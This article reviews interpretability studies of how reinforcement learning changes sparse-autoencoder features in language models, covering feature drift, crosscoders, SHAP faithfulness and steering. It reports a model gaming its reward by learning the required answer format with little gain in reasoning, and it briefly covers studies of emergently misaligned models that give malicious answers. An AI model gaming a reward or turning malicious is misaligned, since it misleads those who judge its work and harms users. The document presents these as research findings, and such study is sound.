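Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list seldom has one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that rewrites the list $x$ as a combination of internal features, only a few of which are active at once. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the definition

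$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a$ lists the activations of the features, $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, which training brings close to $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the layer's activations.

People name a feature after the text that activates it most, and these names can mislead. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few tokens associated with these features into text that contained no reasoning activated 45 to 90 percent of them, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

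The two training studies below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same problem, and a program gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It then makes the tokens of responses with a positive $\hat A_i$ more probable and those of the others less probable. If 2 of 8 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, $\hat A_i$ is 1.73 for each successful response and −0.58 for each of the others. All the tokens in a response have the same $\hat A_i$, so the reward doesn't indicate which step was useful.

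### The same features at 13 checkpoints

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, on mathematics problems for 600 steps and saved it every 50 steps. They trained one autoencoder per layer on activations from all 13 checkpoints and then froze it, so any change they measured had to come from the model rather than the autoencoder. If they had trained a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 4974 at step 0 would have been unrelated to feature 4974 at step 600.

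The dictionary for layer 27 has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. The drift of feature $f$ is the change in its mean activation:

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(600)-\bar a_f(0)$$

Only about ten features drifted substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. The strengthened features mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of reasoning steps. The weakened features responded more to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text.

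Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a small, focused edit near the output. The evidence that the edit is focused is stronger than the evidence that it is small. The dictionary fails to reproduce just over half of the variance in the activations, so the measurement would miss changes in that half. The main drift figures also come only from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, whereas *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that reasoning unfolds over many generated tokens. The scale of the drift is also unclear, because a comparison of several training runs lists drifts of up to 0.81 for some of the same features.

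### What the reward curve hides

The program gave a reward only if the answer was correct and enclosed in the required pair of tags or box. Du and colleagues call this *strict* accuracy. *Lenient* accuracy counts a correct answer in any format.

| Measure | Before training | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Lenient accuracy | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| Responses with the wrapper | 9.2% | 53.3% |

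The reported confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems. Correct answers in any format rose only from 33 to 37, while responses with the wrapper rose from 11 to 64. Someone who saw only the reward curve, where the success rate more than tripled, could reasonably infer that the model had become much better at reasoning.

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the share of responses with the wrapper. By that formula, the change in format alone would have raised strict accuracy from about 2.5 to 14.7 percent, and the change in lenient accuracy alone to 2.8 percent. The short training therefore mainly made answers easier for the program to extract. In one problem about DVDs, the model worked out the correct answer, 7, before and after training, but only the trained model put it in tags.

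Longer training had a larger effect. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the original model in that test. About 86 percent of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, but the gains in reasoning built up more slowly, so large early drift was a poor indicator of when reasoning improved.

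A reward curve can also fail to show a change for the worse. In another run, the reward stayed high while responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because the model had learned to give only the answer. On new problems, the same checkpoints still produced responses of normal length.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

In April 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate complete solutions written by a stronger model. They trained the same base models both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. To compare a trained model with its base, they used a *crosscoder*, an autoencoder that reads the activations of both models and has a separate decoder for each. The score of feature $k$ is

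$$\text{NRN}_k=\frac{\lVert W^{\text{trained}}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}{\lVert W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1+\lVert W^{\text{trained}}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the two models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few with scores near either extreme.

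The researchers also listed the 50 highest-scoring features at each of five checkpoints. Many of the same features stayed on the list throughout supervised fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the lists from consecutive checkpoints hardly overlapped until late in training.

This turnover is hard to interpret because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues explain that feature numbers from separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. The high overlap under supervised fine-tuning suggests that the numbering was at least partly consistent. But few features stand out under reinforcement learning, so the top 50 may have nearly equal scores, and small errors could change the ranking. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint would show how much turnover the method produces by itself.

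| | Du and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Layer | Late (27 of 28), with others for comparison | Middle |
| Measure | Change in mean activation | Relative size of the decoder weights |
| Training | 600 steps, with a longer run of 2,000 more | One pass through the problems, about 370 batches |
| Features that changed most | Largely the same few throughout | Different ones at most checkpoints |

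Both studies find that reinforcement learning leaves most features largely unchanged. They differ on whether the same few features account for the change throughout training, but these results may not conflict. One study found turnover among these features in a middle layer, where the fixed dictionary showed little drift, and a feature's decoder weights can change without its mean activation changing. Training lengths are also hard to compare, since a step in one study may not cover as many responses as a batch in the other.

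### A change in activation is not a contribution

A feature's effect on the output depends on how active it is and on how later layers use it. Suppose one unit of activation in feature A changes the model's preference between two tokens by 0.1, and one unit in feature B changes it by 5. If training raises A's mean activation by 0.06 and B's by 0.01, A's activation has changed six times as much, but its contribution has grown by only 0.006, compared with 0.05 for B. Training can also change a feature's contribution without changing its mean activation, by altering the later layers.

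Arad and colleagues found that features that closely track the input seldom have a clear effect on the output. In the language model Gemma 2, one feature responds to the word "primary", but strengthening it doesn't usefully steer what the model writes. Another feature makes the model write about hair, although other text activates it more strongly than words for hair do.

SHAP is supposed to measure contributions, so one might expect it to do better than activation changes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested it using film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an older language model that was not trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's features whether a review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for the classifier. They then *steered* GPT-2 with each of 116 features,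 raising the feature's activation while the model ran, and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

The size of the SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the size of the steering effects. The rank correlation was 0.256, so one ranking accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the other. The sign of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects (correlation −0.054). The classifier's weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410.

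Averaging probably explains much of the mismatch in direction. The tested reviews and the background reviews come from the same collection, so a feature's positive and negative scores nearly cancel, as SVERL's scores for behaviour do. The sign of the small remaining average is mostly chance. Scores for single reviews avoid this problem, but among active features their correlation with the direction of the effect of removing a feature was still only 0.144. The mismatch may also arise partly because SHAP explained the classifier, while steering acted on GPT-2.

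### Steering and ablation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied models that gave malicious answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice in one. They used changes in activation only to shortlist 1,000 of 2.1 million features, choosing those whose activation had risen most. They then steered with each and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled the behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) call activation shifts alone "only correlational". They keep a feature only if steering with it produces the bad behaviour in the original model and steering against it reduces the behaviour in the fine-tuned one.

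Du and colleagues steered the untrained model with the features that GRPO had strengthened. At the best setting, strict accuracy was 19.2 percent, lenient accuracy was 33.3 percent, and 60.0 percent of responses had the wrapper, all close to the results after training. Steering with random directions produced no such peak, and doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. This is good evidence that the strengthened features can cause the change in format.

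They also removed the contribution of a set of features they had linked to arithmetic, a method called *ablation*. Lenient accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while ablating a set of formatting features changed it by less than 1 point. Amplifying the arithmetic features in the untrained model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The trained model therefore relies on these features for arithmetic, but activating them is not enough to reproduce what it learned.

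Shi and colleagues looked for features that help a model trained on mathematics answer other kinds of questions. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and selected features that were more active in the trained model across five tasks. Setting these features to zero made the trained model get 14 to 46 percent of the questions wrong. Holding them at a high value in the base model let it answer 12.5 to 56 percent correctly.

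These results are less convincing than they look, because the trained model started with every question right and the base model with every question wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score or raise the base model's. On two further tasks, the base model gained no more than random guessing would have given it. It gained 23 to 24 percent on LogiQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, and 28 to 33 percent on PIQA, where guessing between two would give about 50 percent. The study reports no control that amplifies randomly chosen features on the same questions, which would show how much of the gain depends on the selected features.
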